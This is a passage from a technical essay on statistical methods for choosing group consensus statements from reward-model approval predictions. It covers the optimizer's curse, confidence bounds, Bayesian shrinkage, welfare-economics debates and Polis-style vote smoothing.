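The gap between the predicted and reported minimums would measure the score bias for each combination of K and n. Comparing the reported minimums of the statements chosen by the minimum and mean rules would show whether the minimum rule helps the least satisfied member. The random drafts would help identify the type of error. If the predictions for one person are too high on all three drafts, or too low on all three, the model has an offset for that person. If the predictions for nearly everyone are too high on one draft, the error is shared across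 members.

The two ratings would also help with the bias in the reported minimum. The lowest first rating is too low on average. The second rating by the person who gave it is, if anything, too high on average, because that person may not be the least satisfied member. If the rating errors are independent and average zero, the true minimum lies between the two averages.

A few dozen rounds should be enough to detect a score bias as large as σ. At one minute per rating and the £15 an hour that Bakker and colleagues paid, 100 rounds would cost about £17,500. Detecting a small difference between the rules' choices could take ten times as many rounds. A cheaper first step would be to apply a reward model to the public data from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which groups of about five people rated several statements per question, and compare the predicted minimums with the reported ones.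 This would only cover small values of K and n.

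## Lower confidence bounds on each person's approval

The rules so far give an unreliable prediction the same weight as a reliable one. A lower confidence bound is the predicted approval minus a safety margin, which is larger when the prediction is less certain. The procedure has four steps.

1. For each person and statement, estimate the standard deviation of the prediction error. Call this estimate s.
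2. Lower each predicted approval û to û − zs, where z sets how cautious the system is. Replace any negative result with zero.
3. Apply the minimum or the product to the lowered values.
4. Choose the statement with the highest result.

Suppose the least satisfied member has a predicted approval of 0.55 ± 0.05 for one statement and 0.60 ± 0.15 for another, where the number after ± is s. The plain minimum rule picks the second statement. With z = 1, the scores become 0.50 and 0.45, so the lower bound picks the first. The choice switches at z = 0.5.

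If the predictions are right on average, the second statement is better for its least satisfied member by 0.05. The group gives that up for a smaller risk that someone's approval turns out much lower than predicted.

### When every prediction is equally uncertain

If s is the same for every person and statement, the lower bound cannot change the choice under the minimum rule. Subtracting the same amount from every prediction lowers the smallest one by exactly that amount:

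min(û₁ − zs, …, ûₙ − zs) = min(û₁, …, ûₙ) − zs

Every statement's score falls by zs, so the ranking stays the same (unless scores reach zero and tie) and the bias against evenly approved statements is not reduced. In the earlier example, where all five people approved of statement A at 0.64 and B had one dissenter at 0.60, B still wins 73 percent of the time for any moderate z. If a developer knows only one overall error size for the reward model and chooses by the minimum, this method makes the reported score more conservative but does not improve the choice.

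Lowering every predicted approval by the same amount can change which statement has the highest product. Suppose four people's predicted approval of one statement is 0.8 and a fifth person's is 0.2, while all five have a predicted approval of 0.6 for another. The products are 0.082 and 0.078, so the first statement wins. Lowering every prediction by 0.1 gives 0.024 and 0.031, so the second wins. This halves the dissenter's predicted approval of the first statement but reduces each supporter's by only an eighth. Among statements with equal products, lowering all predictions equally always favours the one with the most even approval.

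Subtracting a constant counteracts the product rule's lean towards drafts with a dissenter by moving the zero point for approval, not by correcting an error. It makes the rule more egalitarian even if the predictions are perfect, so a designer who sets z high out of caution is also making a choice about fairness. With s = 0.1 and z = 2, for example, anyone whose predicted approval is 0.2 or less vetoes the statement.

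### From individual bounds to a bound for the group

A lemma by Cousins converts bounds on each person's approval into bounds on the group's score. If, with probability at least 1 − δ, everyone's true approval is simultaneously within that person's margin of error, then with at least that probability the group's true score lies between the score with every estimate lowered by its margin and the score with every estimate raised by its margin. This holds for any monotone welfare function, meaning one that never falls when someone's approval rises. The mean, the minimum and the product are all monotone, so the same margins can be used for all three.

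In later work, Cousins extends the guarantee to every candidate at once. The bound therefore holds even for a winner picked for its high score, so the optimizer's curse doesn't invalidate it.

Covering more predictions requires a larger z. The table assumes normal errors and divides a 5 percent risk of failure equally among the predictions. This division is valid regardless of how the errors are correlated.

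| What the bounds must cover | Predictions | z |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one statement | 1 | 1.64 |
| Five people, one statement | 5 | 2.33 |
| Five people, 16 statements | 80 | 3.23 |
| Fifty people, 16 statements | 800 | 3.84 |

With s = 0.1 and z = 3.23, the system subtracts 0.32 from every prediction. If all five people approve of a statement at 0.60, the lower bound on their minimum approval then averages 0.16.

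The minimum rule doesn't need this much caution, because a statement's score can exceed its true minimum only if the bound fails for the member whose true approval is lowest. The score is the lowest of the members' lowered predictions, so if it is above the true minimum, that member's lowered prediction is too. For a single statement, z = 1.64 therefore gives 95 percent confidence for a group of any size, and z = 2.73 is enough to keep that confidence across 16 statements. Even so, everyone would have to approve of a statement at about 0.89 for its lower bound to average 0.5.

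Group size has a similarly mild effect in a bound that Cousins derives without assuming normal errors. With g groups, m observations from each and values in a range of width r, the error in the overall score is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

r√(ln(2g/δ)/(2m))

The margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. At δ = 0.05, going from five groups to fifty widens it by 20 percent. But the bound still requires a lot of data. At the same δ, if each of five people is treated as a group and approvals lie between 0 and 1, reaching a margin of 0.16 takes 100 observations per person.

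Cousins proves this formula for measures of harm that range from the average harm to the harm of the worst-off group. Reversing the sign turns average harm into average approval and the greatest harm into the lowest approval, so the result carries over to the mean and minimum rules, but not to the product's n-th root, the geometric mean. The lemma still applies to the geometric mean, but the resulting interval can be very wide. If four people have predicted approvals of 0.8 and a fifth 0.1, all accurate to within 0.1, the geometric mean could be anywhere from 0 to 0.67.

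### Caution and bias correction point in opposite directions

When people approve of a statement about equally, the minimum of their predicted approvals is already too low on average. Using a lower confidence bound for each person lowers the minimum further, while correcting the bias would require adding to it.

*Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) corrects for this kind of bias in econometrics. Economists often can't determine a quantity, such as the effect of schooling on wages, but can show that it lies below each of several limits, which they estimate from data. The lowest limit is the most informative, but the lowest estimate is on average below the true lowest limit, so the range of possible values looks narrower than it is. The paper's method adds k times its standard error to each estimate before taking the minimum. Less precise estimates therefore rise more and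 are less likely to set the minimum by chance.

The value of k determines what the result means. Since no estimator of such a minimum can be unbiased in general, Chernozhukov and colleagues aim for one that, in large samples, is at or above the true minimum at least half the time. A larger k gives a value that is above it with, say, 95 percent probability. They calculate k from the distribution of the largest error among the estimates that could plausibly be the lowest, so k is smaller when there are fewer such estimates. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024), which applies the method, points out that using only the standard error of the lowest estimate would ignore the uncertainty in the others.

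For five people in contention with independent normal errors, the value of k that is right half the time is 1.13. For a single clear dissenter it is zero. Applied to statements A and B from the earlier example, with σ = 0.1, the two methods give these average scores:

| | A: all five at 0.64 | B: one at 0.60, four at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Plug-in minimum | 0.52 | 0.60 |
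| Lower bound, z = 1.64 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Bias-corrected, contenders known | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The correction restores the right order on average, and A would win a little over 60 percent of the time instead of 27 percent. But the last row assumes we know which people could have the lowest approval. B's supporters are only three standard deviations above its dissenter, so a careful selection procedure might keep them all as possible minimums. Both statements would then get the same correction, and B would keep its advantage.

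The two methods guard against different mistakes. An economist who reports too low a limit claims to know more than the data show, whereas an organiser who reports too high a minimum approval claims more agreement than there is. The lower bound is appropriate when the organiser must be able to defend the statement. The bias correction is better for choosing fairly between an evenly approved statement and one with a dissenter, because a lower bound addresses the bias in that choice only if the uncertainties happen to differ in the right way.

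### Choosing by a lower bound on the whole score

The same three economists and Liyang Sun later used the subtracting version to choose between policies in *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Their rule takes an estimated benefit and a standard error for each option, and picks the option with the highest value of the estimate minus k standard errors. They set k by simulating the largest standardised error across all the options, so that with 95 percent confidence the chosen option's true benefit is at least the reported lower bound, with no further correction for selection.

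The guaranteed limit on the plain rule's loss depends on the largest standard error of any option, since one very noisy option can win by luck. With a large enough k, the cautious rule's limit depends instead on the smallest standard error among the truly best options. This improves the worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't show that the cautious rule does better in a typical case.

The paper's example divides a budget among American social programmes, using estimates of each programme's benefit per dollar of net public cost. Among eight programmes for people over 25, the whole budget under the plain rule goes to the one with the highest estimate, a package of employment services. Under the cautious rule, money goes to Medicaid for single adults and a job-training programme, whose estimates are also among the highest but much more precise. A group that needs one statement can't divide its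 choice among several, but it can favour a statement with precise approval estimates for the same reason.

A small z may not offset the advantage of noisy options. In the simulation of 30 charities described earlier, the speculative charities' errors were four times as large as the grounded ones'. Subtracting one standard deviation (z = 1) would still usually leave a speculative charity on top. The two kinds would have about equal top scores at z ≈ 1.3.

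*Policy Learning with Confidence* subtracts a margin from each option's overall score, not from each person's predicted approval. Suppose five people each have a predicted approval of 0.5 for all 16 drafts, with s = 0.1 and independent errors. Subtracting 3.23s from each prediction lowers it to 0.18 and reduces the product to less than 1 percent of its predicted value. Subtracting 2.73 standard deviations from the logarithm of the product instead reduces the product to about 30 percent of its predicted value. The product of the individual bounds is much lower because it allows for every prediction being far too high at once.

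Lower bounds on each person's approval guard against all the approvals being badly overestimated at once. This almost never happens when the prediction errors are independent, so the bounds are then more cautious than necessary. It can happen when all members share an error, and individual bounds are then sensible because a margin that assumes independence is too small.

### Where the uncertainty estimates come from

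All of this requires a trustworthy s, which usually comes from an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in some random way. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the standard deviation is s. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) builds each member from the same pre-trained language model, gives it a new random final layer and trains it on a random half of the data. Versions that need less compute freeze the language model and train only several small output layers, called heads.

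Heads trained on the same data can give widely different scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten heads on a frozen two-billion-parameter model and compared their scores for identical responses. The variance averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, a standard deviation of about 2. In the usual formula for preferences, a 2-point gap between two responses raises the predicted chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred from 50 to 88 percent. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reported a very similar measurement and found that constant offsets between the models did not fully explain it, because the models also differed on the gap in score between two responses.

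Disagreement within an ensemble shows that a single model's score is unreliable, but the true value can still lie outside the range of the members' scores, because the members can share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested this by letting one reward model pick the best of several outputs and having others score the winner. Models from the same pre-training run as the selecting model also overestimated the winner, compared with models from other runs. All the reward models had performed similarly on data like their training data, so ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed this. Heads that share one frozen model have even more in common than the models in that test.

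For example, suppose ten models each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and all ten share three quarters of the error variance. Their scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.05, but their average is typically off by 0.088. A lower bound based on the spread of the scores and meant to hold 95 percent of the time holds about 82 percent of the time. With z = 3.23, which is meant to make all 80 bounds for five people and 16 statements hold together, two or three would fail on average.

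*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles and related methods by accuracy and calibration, which is the match between stated and actual probabilities. In its experiments, model size and the model used as the starting point for training appeared to matter most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose language models and could have done better by starting from models already tuned to predict preferences. A team building a consensus system might therefore gain more from a better base model than from a more elaborate uncertainty method.

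However, good results on such a test would not establish that s is right for the minimum rule. *RewardUQ* checks the bounds against people's choices between two responses, so it tests the predicted difference between two scores. Like training on pairs, it misses a constant offset in one person's predictions. Lower bounds on approval must also account for the level of approval, and testing that requires ratings on the approval scale. The calibration measure also penalises only bounds that are too narrow. Because very wide bounds pass easily, *RewardUQ* combines calibration with a score for being both confident and correct.

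Another approach is to query one model repeatedly, changing the wording or randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and to use the spread of its answers as s. The spread measures how sensitive the model is to these changes, but it does not reflect errors the model makes every time, such as overrating fluent prose.

Conformal methods set the margin using prediction errors on ratings held out from training. The developer computes how far each prediction was above the actual rating and uses a high percentile of these gaps as the margin. With 100 held-out ratings, the 96th smallest gap gives a bound that holds for a new rating at least 95 percent of the time, provided the new case comes from the same population. This requires no assumption about the shape of the errors, and the margin accounts for shared errors and offsets to the extent that they occur in the held-out data. Because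 the bound is on ratings, the margin also includes the noise in how people rate.

The guarantee is an average over people. Overall coverage can be 95 percent even if the bounds hold 98 percent of the time for nine tenths of people and only 68 percent of the time for the remaining tenth, who may be the people with unusual views. Coverage of a typical prediction also doesn't imply coverage of the winning draft's predictions, which are more likely than others to be too high. Covering 80 predictions together by dividing the 5 percent risk equally among them would take at least 1,599 held-out ratings. If the method produces a single margin for everyone, subtracting it doesn't change the minimum rule's choice, as with any constant s.

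### A veto for the person the model understands least

Margins that differ between people raise a fairness problem. Suppose five members have a predicted approval of 0.70 for a draft, with s = 0.05 for four of them and 0.20 for the fifth. At z = 1.64 the lower bounds are 0.62 and 0.37, so the fifth person's bound alone determines the score. Even if one of the others had a predicted approval of only 0.50, still with s = 0.05, that person's bound would be 0.42, which is too high to affect the score. If the fifth person's uncertainty is similar for every draft, the group will usually get the draft that this person is predicted to like best.

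The margins give members with noisy predictions more influence than they already have under the plain minimum rule. In the earlier group of five with equal approvals, the member with doubled errors had the lowest prediction 31 percent of the time. With lower bounds at z = 1.64, that member has the lowest bound 61 percent of the time. Members could also exploit the rule by writing a vague ten-word opinion instead of explaining their view at length, which would make their approval harder to predict and so increase their influence.

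Lower confidence bounds also make the method less likely to choose a draft that raises a point no member mentioned, because its predicted approvals are more uncertain than those of a draft that repeats the members' own words. Some of the drafts rejected for this reason might have been the best compromise.

Cousins sees the extra weight on uncertain groups as an advantage, arguing that optimising a cautious bound serves understudied groups better because it takes the uncertainty into account. This argument is stronger for a group that researchers have neglected than for an individual who chose to write little.

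The uncertainty also indicates where more information would help most. Cousins proposes an algorithm that repeatedly collects data from the group with the largest expected improvement in the bound relative to cost. In the example, better information about any of the four well-predicted members would leave the lowest bound at 0.37. Asking the fifth person directly, with an answer accurate to about 0.08, would raise it to about 0.57 if they confirmed the prediction of 0.70, removing the veto. If they reported a much lower approval, the group would learn of a real objection.

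This reply assumes that someone can ask the person concerned. If the fifth person is unavailable, or the system represents thousands of people and can contact only a few, the model's uncertainty continues to act as a veto. An organiser could then choose the statement without the margins and publish the lower bound next to it. The 95 percent guarantee would still hold if the bounds covered every candidate statement, and people whose approval is poorly predicted would no longer get extra influence from the margins.

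## Bayesian estimates of each person's approval

Bayesian estimation replaces each prediction with the average true approval of people who receive that prediction. If most approvals lie between 0.5 and 0.7, a prediction of 0.9 is probably too high and one of 0.3 is probably too low, so Bayesian estimation lowers the first and raises the second. Lower confidence bounds, by contrast, lower every uncertain prediction.

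### How shrinkage works

The calculation starts from a prior, a distribution that describes approvals before the reward model has made any prediction. Suppose approvals are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the prediction û adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true approval u, given û, is proportional to

exp(−(u − μ)²/(2τ²)) × exp(−(û − u)²/(2σ²))

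The exponents add up to a quadratic in u, so this distribution, called the posterior, is also normal. It peaks where (u − μ)/τ² = (û − u)/σ². Solving for u gives the posterior mean:

μ + w(û − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Each prediction moves towards μ, and moves further when the errors are large compared with the real differences in approval. The posterior standard deviation is σ√w. With μ = 0.6 and τ = σ = 0.1, w is one half, so a prediction of 0.8 becomes 0.7 and the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.071.

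### Why the optimizer's curse disappears

Let vⱼ be the posterior expectation of statement j's true score, given all the predictions. If the system chooses the statement with the highest v, the winner's score is right on average:

1. The predictions determine which statement wins. Once we know the predictions, learning that a statement has won tells us nothing more about its true score.
2. For any given set of predictions, the winner's true score therefore averages exactly its v.
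3. Since this holds for every set of predictions, it also holds on average over all of them.

No other way of choosing from the same predictions gives a higher true score on average, because every other statement has an equal or lower v.

The argument fails for plug-in scores because they are right on average only when the true approvals are held fixed. The system has the predictions but not the true approvals, so it needs estimates that are right on average given the predictions. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning" in a passage quoted in a comment on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

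For one person and 16 statements, again with μ = 0.6 and τ = σ = 0.1, the highest prediction averages 0.85, but the person's true approval of that statement averages 0.725. Shrinkage moves the 0.85 halfway to 0.6, which gives 0.725.

In this case shrinkage corrects the reported score but doesn't change the choice, because all 16 predictions shrink by the same proportion. The choice can change when some predictions are noisier than others, as in the earlier simulation of 30 charities. There, the formula would move the estimates for speculative charities four fifths of the way to the average, and those for grounded charities only one fifth.

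### Equal shrinkage and the minimum rule

If every prediction shrinks towards the same mean by the same proportion, the minimum rule always makes the same choice as before:

min(μ + w(û₁ − μ), …, μ + w(ûₙ − μ)) = (1 − w)μ + w × min(û₁, …, ûₙ)

The right-hand side rises with the plug-in minimum, so shrinkage does not change the ranking of the statements. In the earlier example, where statement A is evenly approved and statement B has one dissenter, B would still win 73 percent of the time, however strong the shrinkage.

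Equal shrinkage makes the product rule less egalitarian and can change which statement it chooses. Suppose five people's predicted approvals are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.15 for one statement, and 0.6 each for another. The products are 0.061 and 0.078, so the second statement wins. Moving every prediction halfway to 0.6 changes the products to 0.090 and 0.078, so the first statement wins. Subtracting a constant safety margin instead makes the rule more egalitarian.

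A prior can therefore help the minimum rule only if it differs between people or statements, or if the system uses more than the mean of each posterior.

### The expected minimum

The argument that shrinkage removes the curse applies to the posterior expectation of the true score, which under the minimum rule is the expected value of the lowest approval. Shrinking each prediction and then taking the minimum instead gives the expected approval of the person predicted to approve least. That person is often not the least satisfied, especially in a large group.

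The expected value of the lowest approval is never higher than the lowest posterior mean, because the lowest approval can't exceed any one person's approval. If five people have the same posterior mean and independent normal posteriors with standard deviation s, the expected lowest approval is 1.16s below that mean.

There is rarely a simple formula for the expected minimum, but a system can estimate it by sampling:

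1. Draw one complete set of approvals for a statement from the posterior, with all the members' approvals drawn together.
2. Record the lowest approval in the set.
3. Repeat this a thousand times and average the recorded values.

The average of a thousand draws is accurate to about 0.002 when the posterior standard deviations are about 0.07. The system must draw the approvals jointly because the result depends on how they vary together. If two people each have a posterior mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected minimum is 0.60 if their approvals always rise and fall together, 0.54 if they are independent, and 0.52 if one rises whenever the other falls.

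Unlike simple shrinkage, the expected minimum can change the ranking even when all predictions share one prior, though not necessarily in favour of evenly approved statements. Suppose μ = 0.6 and τ = σ = 0.1. One statement has five predictions of 0.5, and another has one prediction of 0.5 and four of 0.8. After shrinkage, both have a lowest posterior mean of 0.55. The first statement has a lower expected minimum (0.47, compared with 0.54 for the second) because any of the five people could be the least satisfied with it.

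This result is correct if people's approvals of a statement are unrelated, because a statement that everyone approves of about equally is then a rare coincidence. If such statements are common, perhaps because the drafting model is set up to produce them, the prior is wrong and the calculation scores them too low.

### Inequality before or after the uncertainty is resolved

Economists have long disagreed over a similar choice. Ex ante egalitarians calculate each person's expected utility and then compare people, which corresponds to the minimum of the posterior means. Ex post egalitarians assess the inequality in each possible outcome and then average over outcomes, which corresponds to the expected minimum. The two calculations give the same answer for the mean. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010) explains that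 anyone averse to inequality has to choose between the two approaches, because John Harsanyi proved that a criterion that maximises expected social welfare and also respects everyone's expected utility must be a weighted sum of utilities.

The best-known argument for the ex ante side is in Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). In Fleurbaey's version, an organiser can give a prize to Ann or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. The prize is worth 4 to whoever wins it. Tossing the coin raises the lowest expected utility from 0 to 2, and Diamond considers it better. The expected minimum is 0 either way, because one of them always gets nothing. Fleurbaey replies that if a fair chance has value, the utilities should already include it, because winning or losing after a fair lottery is a different outcome from winning or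 losing without one.

His own objection is that the ex ante view can justify an option that is certain to turn out badly. In his example, climate change will harm either the low latitudes or the extreme ones, and the distribution of well-being will be much worse either way. If nobody knows which regions will suffer, each person's expected utility may be no lower than before, so an ex ante egalitarian would call the change harmless.

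The same can happen with group statements. Suppose one of two people will approve of a draft at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, and the model gives equal probability to each person being the one at 0.9. Both then have an expected approval of 0.5. Choosing by the minimum of the posterior means therefore selects this draft over one that both would certainly approve of at 0.4, although the selected draft's lowest approval is sure to be 0.1.

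Diamond's argument applies only weakly here, because a prediction error doesn't give members a chance at a benefit the way a coin toss gives Ann and Bob an equal chance at a prize. The members' views already exist, and the uncertainty is only in the system's predictions of them. The expected minimum is the better choice for a group that wants to protect its least satisfied member.

The ex post approach also causes a problem for the product rule. Fleurbaey requires the criterion to follow people's common expected utility when they will all end up equally well off whatever happens. Suppose all five members will approve of one draft at 0.5. For a second draft, there is an equal chance that all five will approve at 0.2 or that all five will approve at 0.7, so each member's expected approval is 0.45. The expected product is 0.031 for the first draft and 0.084 for the second, so the product rule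 chooses the second, although everyone's expected approval of it is lower.

Fleurbaey's solution is to average the "equally distributed equivalent", the level that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. He proves that a criterion must rank options by the expected value of this level if it meets three conditions: the one just described, never preferring an option that is worse in every outcome, and preferring an option without risk if it is better for everyone. Under the minimum rule, the equivalent level is the minimum itself, so the expected minimum meets these conditions. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) also characterises the ex post form of maximin. For Nash welfare, the equivalent level is the geometric mean, so a system should average the geometric mean over the posterior draws instead of the product. In the example, this gives 0.50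 and 0.45, so the first draft wins.

### When the expected product is easy to calculate

A system that uses the raw product can often compute its expected value without sampling. If the members' approvals are independent given the predictions, the expected product equals the product of the posterior means. Each person's approval appears only once in the product, so the posterior standard deviations don't affect the result.

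Multiplying the posterior means gives the wrong expected product when the approvals are correlated given the predictions. This can happen, for example, when nobody is sure how well written a draft is and good writing would please everyone. The correlation raises the expected product, just as correlated errors raised the plug-in product. With five people, posterior means of 0.6, standard deviations of 0.07 and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the expected product is about 7 percent higher than the product of the means.

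### A separate prior for each statement

An obvious way to give the prior more structure is to shrink each statement's predictions towards that statement's own average. Take the earlier pair of statements. All five people truly approve of A at 0.64, while B has one dissenter at 0.60 and four supporters at 0.90. With σ = 0.1, suppose the predictions are

- A: 0.52, 0.58, 0.64, 0.70, 0.76
- B: 0.60, 0.85, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93

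The variance of a statement's predictions is on average τ² + σ², so subtracting σ² gives an estimate of τ². For A, the variance is 0.009, less than the 0.010 expected from errors alone, so the estimate of τ² is zero. All five predictions then move to their average of 0.64, which is A's true minimum.

For B the variance is 0.019, which leaves 0.009 for real differences and makes w about 0.47. The estimate of the dissenter's approval rises from 0.60 to 0.73, about halfway to B's average of 0.84. B still wins, by 0.09 instead of 0.08. Using the expected minimum lowers B's score only to 0.72.

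The minimum rule is meant to protect the dissenter, but shrinkage discounted the dissenter's view. Although the dissenter's prediction was correct, it moved the most, by 0.13, because it was furthest from the average. No supporter's prediction moved by more than 0.05.

If the prior is correct, people with such predictions do have an average approval of 0.73, but that average combines true dissenters with supporters whose approval the model underestimated. For someone whose true approval is 0.60, the estimate is too high by 0.13 on average. Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate over the whole population but less accurate for people with unusual views, which is a reasonable trade under the mean rule but hard to justify under the minimum rule.

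Five predictions are also too few to estimate reliably how divided a group is. If all five members truly agree, the estimate of τ² is zero only 59 percent of the time. If their approvals differ with τ = σ, the estimate is still zero 26 percent of the time, and the system then treats a divided group as unanimous. Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical model, which also treats the parameters of the prior as uncertain. This avoids setting τ² to exactly zero, but it too needs data from many statements to estimate how much groups usually disagree.

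### A prior that allows outliers

A normal prior treats large differences from the average as very unlikely, so it pulls a dissenter's estimated approval toward the average more than a prior that expects occasional dissenters would. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of sharing the group's common approval of a statement, which we estimate with the median prediction. Otherwise the member is an outlier, whose approval is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

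The predicted approval for B's dissenter is three standard deviations below the median of 0.90. Errors that large are rare, so the probability that this person is an outlier rises from 20 to 85 percent. The estimate of their approval is 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.90, or about 0.65. A's lowest prediction is 1.2 standard deviations below its median, so the probability that the person with that prediction is an outlier falls to 11 percent. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the prediction for B's dissenter lowered to 0.55.

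| Lowest approval | A | B | B, dissenter predicted at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Normal prior for each statement | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Prior with outliers | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

With the original predictions, B still wins, but only by 0.02. With the lower prediction, B still wins under the plug-in rule and the normal prior, but A wins under the prior with outliers. No prior could make A win reliably, because A's true lead of 0.04 is less than half the standard deviation of a single prediction error.

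The estimates depend on the prior proportion of outliers, assumed here to be one member in five. If it were one in ten, the estimate for B's dissenter in the original data would be 0.69 instead of 0.65. A developer would have to estimate the proportion from ratings in earlier groups, and it may differ between topics.

Another possibility is to shrink each person's predictions towards that person's own average across all the drafts. Someone who is predicted to dislike every draft would then keep a low estimate. But the low predictions could instead come from a constant offset in the reward model, which this shrinkage would also preserve, and the predictions alone can't distinguish the two cases.

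### Learning the prior from many options

Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the same noisy data that the prior will correct. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (Moon, 2025) applies it, in three steps, to a government that must decide how much to spend on each of many policies.

1. Sort the policies into types, such as job training or child education. For each type, estimate the average effect, and estimate the true spread by subtracting the error variance from the observed variance.
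2. Estimate the shape of the prior from all the policies together, without assuming that it is normal.
3. Calculate each policy's posterior mean benefit and cost, and use these in place of the original estimates.

Moon applies this to 68 American policies. The original estimates give the benefit to recipients per dollar of programme spending:

| Policy | Original estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
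| Kalamazoo Promise college scholarship | $2.01 | $2.06 |
| Moving to Opportunity housing experiment | $18.40 | $3.19 |
| Hope and Lifetime Learners tax credits | −$42.82 | $1.88 |
| Pell Grants in Texas | $85.74 | $43.37 |

The scholarship's estimate has a standard deviation of about $0.64 and barely changes. The housing experiment's estimate has a standard deviation of about $17, and most of the apparent benefit disappears. The tax credits go from receiving the largest spending cut in the plan to receiving a small increase.

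Moon also proves that as the number of policies grows, the welfare lost by not knowing the true prior shrinks towards zero relative to the most the government could gain. The plug-in rule has no such guarantee, because in at least one version of the problem its worst-case loss stays above a fixed level however many policies there are. Uncertainty matters to Moon's government only because it determines how far each estimate should move, whereas a planner who maximises a lower confidence bound penalises uncertainty itself.

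These results don't transfer directly to group statements. Moon's measure of welfare is a weighted sum, so errors on different policies can offset each other, whereas a minimum depends on one person's approval. The proof also assumes that the government spreads its changes over many policies. Moon leaves open the case in which the government changes only one policy, which is closest to picking a single statement.

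### Smoothed vote counts

Some systems multiply shares of votes instead of predicted approvals. Polis, an online platform on which participants vote on one another's statements, sorts people into opinion groups by their voting patterns. It then scores each statement by its group-aware consensus, the product of the groups' estimated agreement rates. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the estimate for each group as

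(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added numbers correspond to a uniform prior, under which every agreement rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the formula gives the posterior mean. If the groups' rates are also independent, the product of these means equals the posterior mean of the true product.

| | 2 of 2 agree | 60 of 80 agree |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Polis estimate | 0.750 | 0.744 |
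| Posterior standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.05 |

After smoothing, the statement with two votes is still slightly ahead, although its lead has almost disappeared and far less is known about it. Ranking by a lower confidence bound would clearly put the other statement first.

The formula pulls every rate towards one half, which is not neutral on a platform where most statements are popular. *Bayesian Averaging*, a web page on smoothing votes, recommends using the platform's past agreement rate instead. If that rate were 80 percent and the prior still counted as two votes, the estimates would be 0.90 and 0.75. Polis's formula gives lower estimates, especially for statements with few votes.

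Smoothing also weakens accidental vetoes under the product rule. If a group has only two voters and both disagree, its estimated agreement rate is 0.25 instead of zero. The formula ignores how the other groups voted, so it does not pull a dissenting group towards the majority. A group in which 4 of 40 people agree still gets only 0.12. The Computational Democracy Project intends a small group united in opposition to be able to keep a statement's score low, but warns that the score can vary significantly with how the software divides voters into groups.

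*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used this score to select principles for training a language model. A sample of 1,002 American adults submitted and voted on statements about how an AI chatbot should behave. After moderation, 275 statements remained, and the software found two opinion groups. The researchers added statements in order of score, highest first, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in an existing set of principles from Anthropic. This made the effective threshold 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85 percent agreement in each group.

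The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 140 per statement if spread evenly. With this many votes, smoothing makes little difference, but sampling error remains. One group was nearly twice the size of the other, and under these assumptions the score of a statement near the threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so sampling error probably determined whether many statements near the threshold became principles.

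### When the prior or the error model is wrong

The guarantee against the optimizer's curse depends on using the correct prior. Several commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* doubted that the remedy solves the problem, and one objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. In the example with one person and 16 statements, the winner's true approval averaged 0.725. If the developer assumes τ = 0.2 when the correct value is 0.1, the predictions shrink too little and the winner's estimate averages 0.80. If the developer assumes τ = 0.05, the predictions shrink too much and the estimate averages 0.65. The same statement wins in each case because all the predictions are equally noisy. When some predictions are noisier than others, a wrong τ can also change which statement wins.

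Leaving a shared error out of the model does more harm in larger groups. Suppose everyone in the group approves of a given statement equally, and this approval varies across 16 statements with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, plus an error shared by the whole group with a standard deviation of 0.05. The developer knows only about the independent errors, so the system shrinks each statement's average prediction to correct for those alone.

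| | n = 5 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight w that the system uses | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Correct weight | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Winner's estimated lead over the average statement | 0.082 | 0.118 |
| Winner's true lead | 0.053 | 0.061 |

With fifty people, the independent errors nearly average out, so the system hardly shrinks the predictions. It reports almost twice the winner's true lead, and a posterior standard deviation of 0.014 when the correct value is 0.036.

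## Scoring the winner on fresh data

Under the mean rule, sample splitting removes the optimizer's curse from the winner's reported score. One set of estimates determines the winner, and a second, independent set provides its score. The errors in the second set did not affect which statement won, so they still average zero.

Suppose one person has a true approval of 0.6 for each of 16 drafts, and the prediction errors have standard deviation σ = 0.1. The winner's first prediction averages 0.78, but a fresh prediction for the same draft averages 0.60. The fresh prediction is right on average for any number of drafts and, unlike shrinkage, needs no prior. Under the product rule, the fresh score is also right on average if the fresh errors are independent across people.

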